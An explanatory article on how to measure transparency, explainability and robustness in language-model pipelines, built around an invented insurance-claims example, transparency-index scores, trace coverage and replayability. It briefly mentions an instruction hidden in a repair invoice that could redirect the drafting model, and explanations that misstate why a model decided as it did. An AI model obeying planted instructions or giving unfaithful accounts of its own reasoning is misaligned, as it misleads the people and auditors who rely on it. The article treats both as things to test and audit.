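# Measuring transparency, explainability and robustness in language-model pipelines

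## What transparency, explainability and robustness mean, and what it takes to measure them

Transparency, explainability and robustness are three properties that governments and standards bodies expect of trustworthy AI systems. Roughly, a system is transparent if people can get information about it, explainable if they can find out why it produced a given output, and robust if it keeps working when conditions change. *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*, a working glossary from the joint AI committee of the international standards bodies ISO and IEC (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42), defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations "in a verifiable way". A company that calls its system robust should therefore give its customers some evidence, usually a number. For systems built on language models, it is often unclear what that number should measure.

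### The parts of a pipeline

A large language model (LLM) is a model trained to continue text. At each step, it computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software picks one, and the process repeats. Given a suitable opening text, the continuation can be an answer, a letter or a choice of action. An LLM pipeline combines one or more model calls with other steps, such as searching documents, using tools and running checks.

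An agent is a model that chooses actions over several steps, usually with tools. The vocabulary standard ISO/IEC 22989 (2022) defines an AI agent more loosely, as an automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals, a definition that would include many thermostats. The survey *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires persistent objectives, planning over multiple steps, and tools that let the system affect something outside itself. In a multi-agent pipeline, several agents with different roles pass work to one another.

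In this invented example, an insurer uses three agents to decide claims. A retriever searches the policy for clauses relevant to the claim. A drafter reads the claim and those clauses, then writes a decision to pay or refuse, with reasons. A reviewer corrects the draft before the insurer sends it. To test the pipeline, the insurer runs it on 200 past claims for which experienced adjusters have agreed on the right decision. The pipeline's final decision matches theirs on 140 of the 200, an accuracy of 0.70.

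Each run leaves a trace, the ordered record of its inputs, outputs, tool calls, messages and versions. For one claim, the trace holds the claim form, the retriever's queries, the clauses it returned, the draft, the reviewer's changes and the final letter. It also holds each model's version and settings. Without these details, nobody could run the same system again after a provider updated a model without notice.

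People need days to read 200 letters closely, so the insurer may use a judge model, which is a language model that scores another model's output. How far to trust such scores is a large, separate question.

### Three questions about one refused claim

Suppose a claimant's kitchen floods and the pipeline refuses to pay, citing an exclusion for gradual leaks.

Transparency concerns what information about the system is available, and to whom. It includes whether the claimant knows that software made the decision, whether an auditor can find out which models the insurer uses and how it tested them, and whether an engineer can open the trace. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), extends transparency to everyone who interacts with a system, including people who do not know they are doing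 so.

Explainability concerns why the system produced this output. The letter cites the leak exclusion. That clause may have been the reason for the refusal, or the drafter might have refused the claim anyway because it arrived late.

A system is robust if it still works when conditions change. For example, the claimant might write three misspelt lines instead of a tidy page, the search tool might return an error, or someone might hide an instruction to the model inside a repair invoice.

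A system can have any one of these properties without the others. The insurer could publish every trace and still be unable to explain why the drafter refused. NIST points out that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or secure, but that it is hard to find out whether an opaque system is either. Accuracy is also separate from all three properties. A pipeline that refused every claim would be perfectly robust in the narrow sense that nothing could lower its performance, and a pipeline that made 140 correct decisions out of 200 could do well or badly on all three.

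### How the frameworks divide the ground

*Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, 2019) sets out seven requirements. NIST lists seven characteristics but draws the boundaries between them differently. ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) fits AI into an existing model of software quality, and ISO/IEC TS 6254 (2025) covers only explainability. None of these texts is itself a law.

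| Document | Transparency | Explainability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-Level Expert Group on AI | A requirement of its own, with traceability and notice that one is dealing with an AI | Part of transparency | Grouped with safety, security, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility |
| NIST | Paired with accountability | Paired with interpretability, apart from transparency | Part of "valid and reliable"; attacks fall mainly under "secure and resilient" |
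| ISO/IEC 25059 | Part of usability, and again of user satisfaction | No heading of its own; one item under societal and ethical risk | Part of reliability, with adversarial inputs included |
| ISO/IEC TS 6254 | Outside explainability | The umbrella term, covering interpretability too | No definition |

Because these definitions differ, two evaluators could run identical tests on the insurer's pipeline and honestly publish different robustness scores. Suppose the drafter follows the hidden instruction in the repair invoice. Under ISO/IEC 25059, that failure lowers robustness, but under the NIST framework it is mainly a security failure. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) puts resistance to attack under safety and uses robustness only for how a system handles repetition, shifts in the data and changes without hostile intent.

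Small differences in wording also change what an evaluator has to check. In the 2022 vocabulary, which ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 reproduces, a system is transparent if appropriate information about it is "made available" to relevant stakeholders. TS 6254 uses "communicated" instead. In the transparency taxonomy 12792 (ISO/IEC, 2025), stakeholders "receive" the information, which the taxonomy sorts into context, system, model and dataset levels. To test availability, an evaluator looks for a document. To test communication, she checks that someone sent it, and to test receipt, she has to ask the stakeholders.

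Explainability has shifted in a similar way. The 2022 definition concerns the system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a form that humans can understand. TS 6254 defines it as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons" for the system's behaviour. An evaluator using the newer wording has to consider the audience as well as the explanation and the system, because a claimant may not understand an explanation that satisfies an adjuster.

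The 2022 vocabulary requires a robust system to maintain its level of performance "under any circumstances", while NIST's definition uses "a variety of circumstances". No finite test can cover every circumstance, so a robustness score applies only to the changes the testers chose, and it means little without a list of them.

NIST also distinguishes the terms by the questions they answer. Transparency addresses what happened, explainability addresses how the system reached a decision, and interpretability addresses why it reached that decision and what the decision means to the user. In TS 6254, ISO/IEC acknowledge "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and choose not to separate explainability from interpretability. Their choice is more practical for language models, because the same generated explanation tends to be used to answer both how and why. It makes sense to keep transparency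 separate from explainability, because an evaluator can check whether a record exists without knowing whether it reveals the cause of a decision. Robustness can include attacks, as long as evaluators report those results separately from the results for ordinary faults.

None of these groupings is final. NIST is revising its framework, and ISO/IEC have a second edition of 25059 in draft.

### From a property to a number

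Explainability is a construct, a property that researchers want to measure but cannot observe directly. An operationalisation is the procedure they choose to turn the construct into a number.

Suppose the insurer measures explainability by the average number of words each decision letter uses to give reasons, which is 180. An engineer then adds "explain thoroughly" to the drafter's instructions. The average rises to 320, a 78% increase in the explainability score, while every decision stays the same. The extra words may be repetition, polite phrases, or clauses that had no bearing on the outcome.

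The trouble here is validity, the degree to which a measure captures the construct that it is meant to capture. Measurement reliability, the degree to which a measure gives the same result when someone repeats it or another rater applies it, is excellent: anyone who counts the words of a given letter gets the same total. A simple equation separates the two kinds of error:

X = T + b + e

X is the score, T is the value we want to measure, b is a constant error from measuring the wrong thing, and e is an error that varies between measurements. Averaging over many measurements reduces e but does not change b. For the word count, e is close to zero but b may be enormous, so the insurer would learn no more about explainability by counting the words in more letters.

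A better operationalisation would show adjusters the reasons for one decision and ask them to predict what the pipeline will do with a slightly different claim. ISO/IEC use a similar term, behavioural accuracy, for how well the outcomes an explanation leads to match the system's actual decisions. Such a test is much closer to what people mean by understanding a decision. But adjusters differ in skill and attention, so e grows, and the insurer needs more adjusters and more claims to get a steady figure. The test is therefore more valid but somewhat less reliable, and considerably more expensive.

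Checklists are another way to operationalise these concepts. The High-Level Expert Group on AI turned its seven requirements into a self-assessment list, ALTAI, which it presented in July 2020 after a pilot with outside organisations. A developer who fills in such a list rates its own work, and a second rater might answer differently. Validity is also a concern, because a developer can truthfully answer "yes" when asked whether explanations exist, even if those explanations are poor.

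The words "valid" and "reliable" are easy to misread because they can describe either an AI system or the test used to measure it. When NIST calls for systems that are "valid and reliable", it means that the system meets the requirements of its intended use and performs as required without failure. In measurement, the same words describe the test, and a reliable test can give consistent scores to a pipeline that is itself unreliable. Raza and colleagues keep the two senses apart by making the system's reliability part of its robustness score and the reliability of measurements a principle for the evaluator.

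Evaluators will be unable to measure some properties. NIST's *Measure* advises organisations to document the characteristics they will not or cannot measure. Leaving a result blank and explaining why is more useful than reporting a proxy such as word count.

### Why language models are harder to measure than classifiers

Measurement is fairly easy for a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of labels. A claims classifier, for example, returns "pay" or "refuse", often with a probability, and the evaluator counts how many labels are correct.

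A language model returns text, which can't be scored by wording alone. Two refusal letters can both be correct without sharing a sentence, and a difference of one word can change what a letter means. A program can extract the decision by searching the letter for "pay" or "refuse", although it sometimes makes mistakes. To score the reasons, the evaluator needs a human reader, a judge model, or a reference answer with a rule for comparing texts. Each of these methods adds measurement error, which is easy to mistake for a fault in the pipeline.

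The text also changes from run to run. Software usually draws the next token at random in proportion to the model's probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often it picks unlikely tokens. Raza and colleagues explain that an evaluator can avoid this randomness on multiple-choice questions by computing which listed answer has the highest probability under the model. This gives the same result every time, but the same model can score differently when it writes out its answer. They therefore advise recording the scoring mode and decoding settings with every result.

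Another 200 claims would have given the insurer a somewhat different total. The standard error of the accuracy is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200) ≈ 0.032, so the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.64 to 0.76. Raza and colleagues want an interval of this kind on every score. The insurer also ran each claim only once, so it cannot tell which claims the pipeline always gets right and which it got right by luck.

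Access to models is often limited as well. Many companies sell the use of a model over the internet but don't release its weights, the numbers set by training. For this reason, ISO/IEC split the term "black box" into "closed box", a system that gives users only its outputs, and "opaque box", a system whose workings people can't understand even if they can look inside. A structure of millions of parameters is usually opaque. An insurer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can look inside it, but the model is still opaque. The insurer can, however, get the full set of token probabilities, whereas outside providers may return only the few highest. Some measures of calibration, the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right, depend on those probabilities.

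A language model can also write explanations of its own decisions, whereas an ordinary classifier offers no reasons, so an analyst has to apply a separate tool to find out which inputs mattered. The insurer's drafter supplies fluent reasons with every letter, but these are also generated text, and nothing in how the model produces them guarantees that they describe how it reached the decision. TS 6254 distinguishes a rationale, which identifies causes that affected the decision, from a justification, which is information sufficient to choose that decision, with no assumption about what did affect it. ISO/IEC count either one as an explanation if it is in a form humans can understand.

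The drafter's letter can therefore justify a refusal well and still misstate how the refusal came about. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches the way the model reached its output, and plausibility is how convincing people find the explanation. The leak exclusion may be a sound ground for refusal, and the letter will persuade the adjuster, even if the late date on the form was the only cause of the refusal. Qi and colleagues warn that explanations can make a system easier to audit, but that unfaithful ones can inflate trust in it. An evaluator who asks adjusters whether the letters seem clear is measuring plausibility, even if the result is reported as something else.

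When several agents work in sequence, a small early error can grow into a serious one by the end, so Qi and colleagues want evaluators to examine the intermediate steps as well as the final output. If the retriever misses the clause that covers burst pipes, the drafter can reason correctly from what it received and still refuse a valid claim. The reviewer may catch this mistake, or may introduce an error into a correct draft. The insurer's 60 wrong decisions could include any mix of these errors, and someone has to read the traces to tell them apart.

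## Scoring what developers disclose about their models

The insurer's traces record what its agents did with each claim, but not how a developer built the model behind the drafter. The insurer depends on what the developer publishes to learn what data the developer used, which tests the model did badly on, and how the developer handles updates.

Since October 2023, researchers at Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) and several other universities have scored developers' disclosures in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. A foundation model is a large model, trained on broad data, that other companies can build on. The researchers score each developer out of 100 for the information it makes public about its flagship model and its practices.

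### How a developer earns a point

An indicator is a question about one piece of information, worth one point or none. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gives each of its 100 indicators a name, a definition, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a good answer. It sorts them into three domains. The 34 "upstream" indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. The 30 "model" indicators cover its properties, abilities, risks and release, and the 36 "downstream" indicators cover usage, policies and monitoring after release.

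Number 16, "Data size", covers whether the developer discloses how much data it used to build the model. The developer must give the amount in suitable units, such as words or tokens, separately for text, images and so on, and to at least one significant figure. It may count only data it trained on. IBM got the point for answering that it had trained its Granite models on 12 trillion tokens, according to Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report*. OpenAI disclosed no figure for its o3 model and scored zero in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*. Vague answers also score zero. When asked how it processes its data, OpenAI replied that its pipeline includes "rigorous filtering", which the scorers found not detailed enough to count.

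To gather evidence for 2025, the team asked 23 companies to write reports addressing all 100 indicators. Seven agreed. The team wrote reports itself for six more, using the companies' websites, model documentation and papers. It also used an AI agent to search the same sources. For the average company, the agent missed information that people had found on 8 indicators and found information that people had missed on 13. The agent also returned material that only looked relevant, so the team reviewed all its findings and made all the scoring decisions.

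Two team members independently scored each of the 1,300 company-indicator pairs and agreed on 89.4% of them. If both had awarded points at random, at the final average rate of 41 in 100, they would have agreed on about 52%. The scorers settled their 138 disagreements by discussion and sent every company its draft scores. Companies then clarified or corrected their answers on an average of 18.9 indicators each, which raised the average score by 9.7 points and AI21 Labs' score by 19.

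The final score is a plain sum:

S = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀₀

Each x is 1 if the company satisfied that indicator and 0 if it did not.

### The results so far

The second edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 14 developers against the same 100 indicators used for 10 developers in 2023. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024. In 2025, the average for 13 developers was 40.69. The table takes scores and changes from Wan and colleagues and from the results page, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). It takes the authorship of each report from Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025).

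| Company | 2025 score | Change from 2024 | Author of the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | 72 | +16 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | Down by less than 10 | Company |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 | Index team |
| Google | 41 | −6 | Company |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 | Company |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 | Company |
| DeepSeek | 32 | New | Index team |
| Meta | 31 | −29 | Company |
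| Alibaba | 26 | New | Index team |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 | Index team |
| Midjourney | 14 | New | Index team |
| xAI | 14 | New | Index team |

Companies disclosed the least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and mix of languages. On average they satisfied 15% of those indicators, and eight companies satisfied none. The averages were 25% for data on how people use the models, 26% for computing power and 29% for the models' reach and impact. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests it reports results on. All 13 published terms of use and a change log.

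No 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026. (Citations dated 2026 refer to the version of the 2025 paper that Wan and colleagues published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*.) At least one of the gaps remained that December, when Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, urged developers to publish how much computing power they use to train each model.

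### How much of the 2025 fall is real

The researchers changed the indicators, the set of companies and the way they gathered information in the same year, so the drop from 58 to 41 doesn't necessarily mean that transparency collapsed.

Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 new ones and derived the other 36 from old ones, often making them stricter. For example, a company could once earn a point with any clear description of several capabilities, however broad. It now has to list the capabilities it specifically optimised for in post-training, the later stages of training that shape how a model behaves. A few changes made points easier to get, such as requiring developers to name only their five largest data sources of each kind.

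Much of the headline fall comes from the change in which companies were scored. The four newcomers averaged 21.5. Based on the changes in the table, the nine companies scored in both years fell by an average of only 5 to 6 points, about a third of the headline figure. The seven that wrote their own reports both times fell by an average of 1 to 2 points. That last average is a little misleading, because large gains by IBM and Writer nearly cancelled the other five companies' losses.

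Scores also depend on who writes the report. In 2025, reports written by companies averaged 54 points, and those written by the index team averaged 25. Mistral's score fell 37 points, the largest drop of all, in the year it stopped writing its own report. A company can publish new facts in its report, whereas the team can only find what is already public. The companies that declined to write one may also be more secretive. To check this, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something already public, such as downloadable weights or terms of use. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of these six points and the others averaged 3.5, so both explanations probably hold.

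Individual facts are better evidence than the averages. In 2024 AI21 Labs said it had trained its model on 1.2 trillion tokens, but in 2025 it gave no figure. A comparison with Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024) confirms that the rule for that indicator had hardly changed. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Meta had previously given the number of chips it trained on, but for Llama 4 it gave only their type and the total hours. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes that Meta also released no technical report for that model. Companies also became less willing to take part. Of those contacted, 74% agreed to submit reports in 2024 and 30% in 2025.

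Some developers, then, did withdraw information that they had once published. The 17-point drop greatly overstates how much the typical returning company changed.

### What the points measure

Two scorers agreed on nine out of ten pairs, so the index has good reliability. Its validity is less certain, because a point shows only that a company made a specific enough statement.

A developer can earn a point for a statement that isn't true. IBM reported that it trained its Granite 3.0 8B model on 768 chips over 120 days. That would be about 2.2 million chip-hours if the chips ran without a break, but IBM gives the total as 832,102. Pauses in training could explain the gap. IBM earned one point for the number of chips and another for the duration, and the scorers only repeated the figures in their published comments. Most of these figures also describe Granite 3.0, while the index lists Granite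 3.3. For quantities like energy use, the scoring rules require an estimate and a method, but no proof that either is right.

Points also differ in how much information they represent. IBM stated that it used no customer data and acquired no new human-written data for training. Those two statements earned it five points, because three of the indicators cover details of practices that IBM does not have. A company that does hire people to write training data must disclose their instructions, pay, location and protections to earn the same points. A company can also earn a point by explaining that a contract forbids it to answer, as IBM did for one of its data suppliers. Because the total weights all indicators equally, a company gets as much credit for publishing terms of use as for revealing what its model was trained on.

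A company can also raise its score by putting more effort into responding. Companies gained an average of 9.7 points after seeing their drafts, through emails and meetings and without changing any model. Some of that gain reflected newly public information, which is what the researchers want, but a company with a busy legal team and no time for questionnaires will look more secretive than it is.

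### Why the authors still want an index

Wan and colleagues argue that "transparency" is too vague to guide anyone until somebody measures it, and that measuring it repeatedly reveals changes that are hard to notice as they happen. They also want to change behaviour. When the index launched in 2023, Rishi Bommasani, one of its leaders, hoped the comparison would motivate companies to improve, according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

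Some evidence suggests that scoring encourages companies to disclose more. In 2024, companies made new information public on 16.6 indicators on average. In 2025, IBM satisfied six indicators that no other company did, and it now advertises its score of 95 in IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*. The prospect of a high score can also encourage companies to write for the scorers. Wan and colleagues observe that almost every IBM answer copies the format of their example answers.

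The index also argues that secrecy is largely a choice, since IBM satisfied all 34 upstream indicators while Midjourney and Mistral satisfied none. This is only partly convincing. IBM put the total cost of its 8-billion-parameter model at $10 million, and a company that has spent far more on a frontier model may have more to lose by describing it. Still, IBM's result shows that a commercial developer can fully disclose the upstream information the index asks for.

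### What a pipeline builder inherits

The insurer would learn little from its supplier's total score and much more from the separate answers, because each missing answer shows something the insurer can't know about its own pipeline.

Suppose the insurer edits the drafter's instructions and reruns the 200 test claims, and the drafter gets 124 right instead of 140. The edit may have caused the drop, or the supplier may have updated the model between the two runs. To tell which, the insurer needs to know exactly which model version it used in each run. Six of the 13 companies (Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI) disclosed no protocol for versioning and retiring models, though all of them kept a change log.

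A model that scores well on published insurance-law questions may have seen them in training, and none of the 13 discloses enough about test overlap for the insurer to rule this out. The insurer's own 200 claims are safer evidence as long as they have never been online. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published evaluations of how well their safeguards work, so a customer of any other developer would have to test for itself whether the drafter obeys an instruction hidden in a repair invoice.

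Downloadable weights are only a limited guide to how much a developer discloses. The five developers of models with such weights averaged 50 points in 2025, against 35 for the other eight, but three of them (DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba) scored below the overall average. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the standard definition of open-source AI. The insurer could run such a model on its own machines and record every step, yet still not know what data it was trained on.

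These gaps carry over into the insurer's own documentation. If an auditor asks what data shaped the decisions, the insurer may only be able to answer "not disclosed by supplier". If its three agents use models from three different suppliers, the insurer needs a separate entry for each model, because good documentation of the retriever's model doesn't fill gaps in the drafter's.

### Checking model cards and system cards for completeness

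Most of this information, where it exists, is in model cards and system cards. A model card is a document published with a model that describes its intended use, training, test results and limits. A system card covers the deployed system, including the safeguards around the model. Neither has a fixed format. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) examined the documentation of five frontier models and 100 model cards from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, and found 947 different section names, including 97 for usage information. Over 90% of the Hugging Face cards described the model's architecture, but only about 65% mentioned safety evaluation, often superficially.

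To check completeness automatically, Mamirov and colleagues wrote a list of items that a card should cover and gave each a weight. For each item, a program searches the web for relevant documents. Three language models then independently label the disclosure "detailed", "mentioned" or "absent", and the majority label counts. Safety evaluation and critical risks carry 45% of the total weight, and training data 15%. Checking 50 models cost less than $3. (Anyone who wants to repeat the exercise should start from the paper's table, which lists 36 items, although the text gives 23.)

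At that price an insurer could check its suppliers every week, but someone would need to check the labels. If the search misses a document, the program reports "absent", just as it would if the document didn't exist. Majority voting doesn't remove errors that the three models share, and Mamirov and colleagues give no figure for agreement with human raters. The agent that Wan and colleagues tested was weakest on upstream questions, probably because answering them requires close reading of a few long documents. A person should therefore read the card before the insurer holds a missing item against a supplier.

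The choice of weights can matter as much as the labels. Mamirov and colleagues put xAI at about 80%, while Wan and colleagues gave it 14 out of 100, although the two teams used different criteria and did not score the same set of models. The effect is easy to reproduce with an invented card for the drafter's model. Let a detailed item count as 1, a mentioned item as 0.5 and an absent item as 0:

| Item | Label | Value |
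|---|---|---|
| Version and update policy | Detailed | 1 |
| Training data | Absent | 0 |
| Known limits | Mentioned | 0.5 |
| Languages | Mentioned | 0.5 |
| Tests for invented facts | Detailed | 1 |

With equal weights, completeness is 3 / 5 = 0.60. If the insurer cares most about invented facts and gives that item a weight of 4, the score rises to 6 / 8 = 0.75. If it instead gives training data a weight of 4, the score falls to 3 / 8 ≈ 0.38. The card is the same in all three cases, so the insurer should report the five labels alongside the score.

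## Measuring what a running pipeline records and reports about itself

The insurer needs the trace from its own pipeline to find out what happened to one claim, because a supplier's documentation describes a model only in general. The trace needs enough detail for someone to reconstruct the run months later.

### What a trace has to hold

An event is a single thing that happens during a run, such as a model call, a search or a message from one agent to another. The table shows what a useful trace would contain for the drafter's work on the flooded-kitchen claim. The prompt is the text that the insurer's software sends to the model, including its standing instructions.

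| Field | Entry for the drafter's step | What an auditor can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Claim form and four policy clauses | Whether the drafter ever had the burst-pipe clause |
| Output | Draft refusal citing the leak exclusion | What the reviewer changed later |
| Model version | The supplier's dated name for the model | Whether the supplier had updated the model |
| Prompt version | Drafter instructions, version 14 | Whether someone had just edited the instructions |
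| Tool call | Policy date check, with arguments and result | Whether a tool failed or returned wrong data |
| Sender and receiver | Retriever to drafter | Which agent supplied the clauses |
| Time | 14 March, 10:42:07 | Which edition of the policy applied |

The minimum list from Qi and colleagues is longer and includes permission checks, errors, the decisions of any safety filter, and every time a person approved a step or took over. Raza and colleagues, in their unified framework, want the logger to run in a separate process from the agent, so that the log doesn't depend on the agent's own account of what it did and is more likely to survive if the agent crashes.

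### How OpenTelemetry represents a run

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how software records its own activity, so engineers can use the same tools to read records from many vendors. Its conventions for generative AI represent a trace as a tree of spans, where a span is a timed record of one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* explains that the top span covers the call to an agent, and the spans below it cover each model call and tool call.

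OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* provides fields for the agent's name and version, the conversation, the temperature and the random seed (a number that fixes the software's random choices). It also has separate fields for the model requested and the model that answered, so an insurer that requests "gpt-4" could see if "gpt-4-0613" answered instead.

The April 2026 version has no dedicated field for two items in the table, the prompt's version and the receiver of a message, though it has one for the agent's version. An engineer can sometimes work out which agent called which from the shape of the tree. But if a coordinating program calls the insurer's three agents in turn, their spans appear side by side, and the tree doesn't show that the drafter got its clauses from the retriever. The insurer would have to add its own fields for the prompt's version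 and the receiver.

The default settings leave a bigger gap. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises toolmakers not to capture instructions, inputs or outputs unless the user opts in, and it makes recording the arguments and results of tool calls optional too. This is sensible because the text is bulky, costly to store and often private. An insurance claim, for example, may describe someone's injuries or the contents of their home. For live systems that handle such data, OpenTelemetry recommends keeping the text in a separate store with its own access controls and putting only a reference to it in the span. It had not yet standardized the format of those references.

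The conventions may still change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a post for the software vendor TrueFoundry, reports that they moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release as of 21 August. It also notes that a span appears only if the software that runs the agents emits it, so adopting the standard gives the insurer a format for its events but does not ensure that it captures them.

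### Trace coverage and the missing tenth

Trace coverage is the share of expected events for which the trace holds a complete record:

trace coverage = events with complete records / expected events

Qi and colleagues call this the decision coverage rate and want a minimum value for it before anyone releases an agent.

Suppose each claim in the insurer's pipeline should produce 12 events: the claim's arrival, five model calls, three tool calls, two messages between agents and the final letter. The 200 test claims should then produce 2,400 events. The insurer finds complete records for 2,160 of them, so coverage is 2,160 / 2,400 = 0.90.

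That sounds high, but how much it is worth depends on where the other 240 events fall.

| Where the 240 gaps fall | Coverage | Claims with a complete trace |
|---|---|---|
| All 12 events of 20 claims | 0.90 | 180 of 200 |
| Four events in each of the 60 wrong decisions | 0.90 | 140 of 200 |
| At random | 0.90 | About 56 of 200 |
| Every policy search, plus 40 other events | 0.90 | None |

If each event in a 12-event run independently has a 0.9 chance of a complete record, the chance that all 12 records are complete is 0.9¹² ≈ 0.28. This chance falls as runs get longer, so coverage that is adequate for a three-step pipeline can be poor for an agent that takes fifty steps.

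The second row is probably the most worrying, because gaps and failures often have the same cause. A timeout that cuts off the policy search can also cut off the record of the search. The drafter then refuses a claim because it didn't have the relevant clause, and no record shows that the clause was missing. The insurer would have complete records of its 140 correct decisions but would be missing a third of the events from each decision it most needs to investigate. To detect this, it should report coverage separately for each type of event and each agent, and compare the coverage of right and wrong decisions.

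The expected total must come from somewhere other than the log. If the insurer counts only the events its logger detected, lost events are missing from both the numerator and the denominator, and coverage rises towards 1. A fixed pipeline has a known number of steps. When an agent chooses its own steps, the number isn't known in advance, but the insurer can compare the trace with independent counts, such as the model calls on the supplier's bill or the queries in the search server's own log.

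It also has to define "complete". Under OpenTelemetry's defaults, the insurer could have a span for every model and tool call but none of the text. Coverage of those events would be 1 if an evaluator counts spans, but 0 if the evaluator requires inputs and outputs. Some tools also shorten long messages to save space, and a separate text store may delete its contents after a fixed period while the references stay in the trace. The insurer should therefore check coverage again on records as old as those an auditor is likely to need.

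A complete record can still be wrong. Raza and colleagues would audit the logger of a multi-agent system to confirm that it assigns each event to the agent that caused it. Qi and colleagues add a separate measure, the compliance verification rate, which is the share of behaviour that someone can verify against the rules. This rate must be based on logged evidence, not on the agent's free-text reasons. If the reviewer writes "I checked the policy dates", the insurer should look for the date check among the tool calls.

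### Where each item came from

Provenance is the record of which earlier item each item came from. For example, a final letter came from a particular draft, the draft's clauses came from a search result, and the search result came from one edition of the policy. A trace can contain all four items without recording the links between them, especially when there are several drafts or searches for the same claim.

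Provenance completeness is the share of items needing a source that have a working link to the right one. Suppose an insurer's 200 letters cite 500 clauses, and 475 of those citations link to a stored search result. Completeness at that step is 475 / 500 = 0.95. If three more links, each equally complete and failing independently, connect the search result to the original policy file, an auditor can trace about 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81 of the citations back to that file. Someone also has to open a sample of the links to check them, because software can easily attach the wrong edition of a policy to a letter.

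A hash, a short code computed from a file, helps with that last check because even a small change to the file produces a different code. If the trace stores the hash of each clause, the auditor can confirm that the text on file today is the text the drafter received. In an earlier survey, *Transparency in Agentic AI*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) propose a Minimal Explanation Packet for auditors, which bundles such hashes with a summary of the agent's plan, its tool traces, and any changes in policy or fairness results. They haven't tested it on a deployed system, and they observe that existing research doesn't adequately address what to record and how to verify the records.

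Provenance shows which material reached the drafter. Whether the clause supports the letter's statements, or had any influence on the decision, takes other tests.

### Running a claim again

Replayability is the degree to which someone can rerun the pipeline from its records and get the same result. Measuring it requires separate counts of how often the records contain everything needed for a rerun and how often the rerun matches the original result.

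For a single agent, Raza and colleagues list five things a rerun needs: the version of the environment, the task specification, the agent's configuration, the decoding settings and the random seed. With several agents, the evaluator must also fix which agents take part, how they connect and communicate, and the system's rules for assigning work. Qi and colleagues add frozen copies of whatever the search tool could find. Without them, a rerun might retrieve a clause that the insurer added to its database after the original run.

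Suppose 170 of the 200 claims have everything on the list, so the share ready for replay is 0.85. The insurer reruns 50 of these and gets the same decision on 46, a match rate of 0.92. Matching the full text of the letters would be a much stricter test, and the insurer should say which test it used.

The four mismatches don't necessarily mean the records are deficient. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran each of their agent tasks five times, with the temperature at zero wherever the model allowed it. Agents that could solve a task often did not solve it in all five runs. Tiny rounding differences, which depend partly on how busy the provider's servers are, can change a token and then everything after it. In OpenTelemetry's description of the seed field, using the same seed only makes the same result "more likely".

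The insurer therefore needs a baseline. It can run some claims twice within a few minutes, when nothing should have changed, and see how often the decisions match. If that rate is also about 0.92, the records are as good as they can be. If it is 0.99, something the trace doesn't record has probably changed since the original runs.

The engineer can also replay a run more cheaply by feeding the stored model outputs back into the pipeline instead of calling the models again. This tests the software around the models exactly, and it works even after the supplier has retired a model, but it can't show what the drafter would have done with a different clause.

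### What builders mean by transparency

Coverage, provenance and replayability mostly suit engineers and auditors, and other people may want something else from a transparent pipeline. *So There's a Catch-22 Here* (Naik, Passi and colleagues, June 2026) reports interviews with 13 early adopters who both build and use multi-agent systems at one large technology organisation. Eight had technical jobs, such as software development, and five had non-technical ones, such as design. Each had built at least a prototype that they used in their daily work. The researchers held hour-long interviews, recorded nine hours in total, and labelled recurring ideas with 89 codes.

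The participants disagreed about what transparency meant. One took it to mean open models and code that a stranger could run. Another wanted users to know what a system can't do, which product descriptions rarely mention. Several wanted to see inside the system to find bugs, though one of them thought it was too early to give most users that view. One participant, who expected to look at records mainly after something surprising happened, wanted an audit log of what each agent fetched, which tool it picked and why, and how the agents interacted. Others talked about diagrams of agents passing messages, model cards, measures of bias in the output, or proof that the system works.

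The last of these leads to the dilemma in the title. According to one participant, people need transparency before they can trust a system with business operations, but they won't ask for it until someone has convinced them the system works. Builders therefore have little reason to spend money on records early. Organisations ask for transparency later, once they depend on the system, and often after something has gone wrong. Another participant said developers think about transparency "when things don't go as expected".

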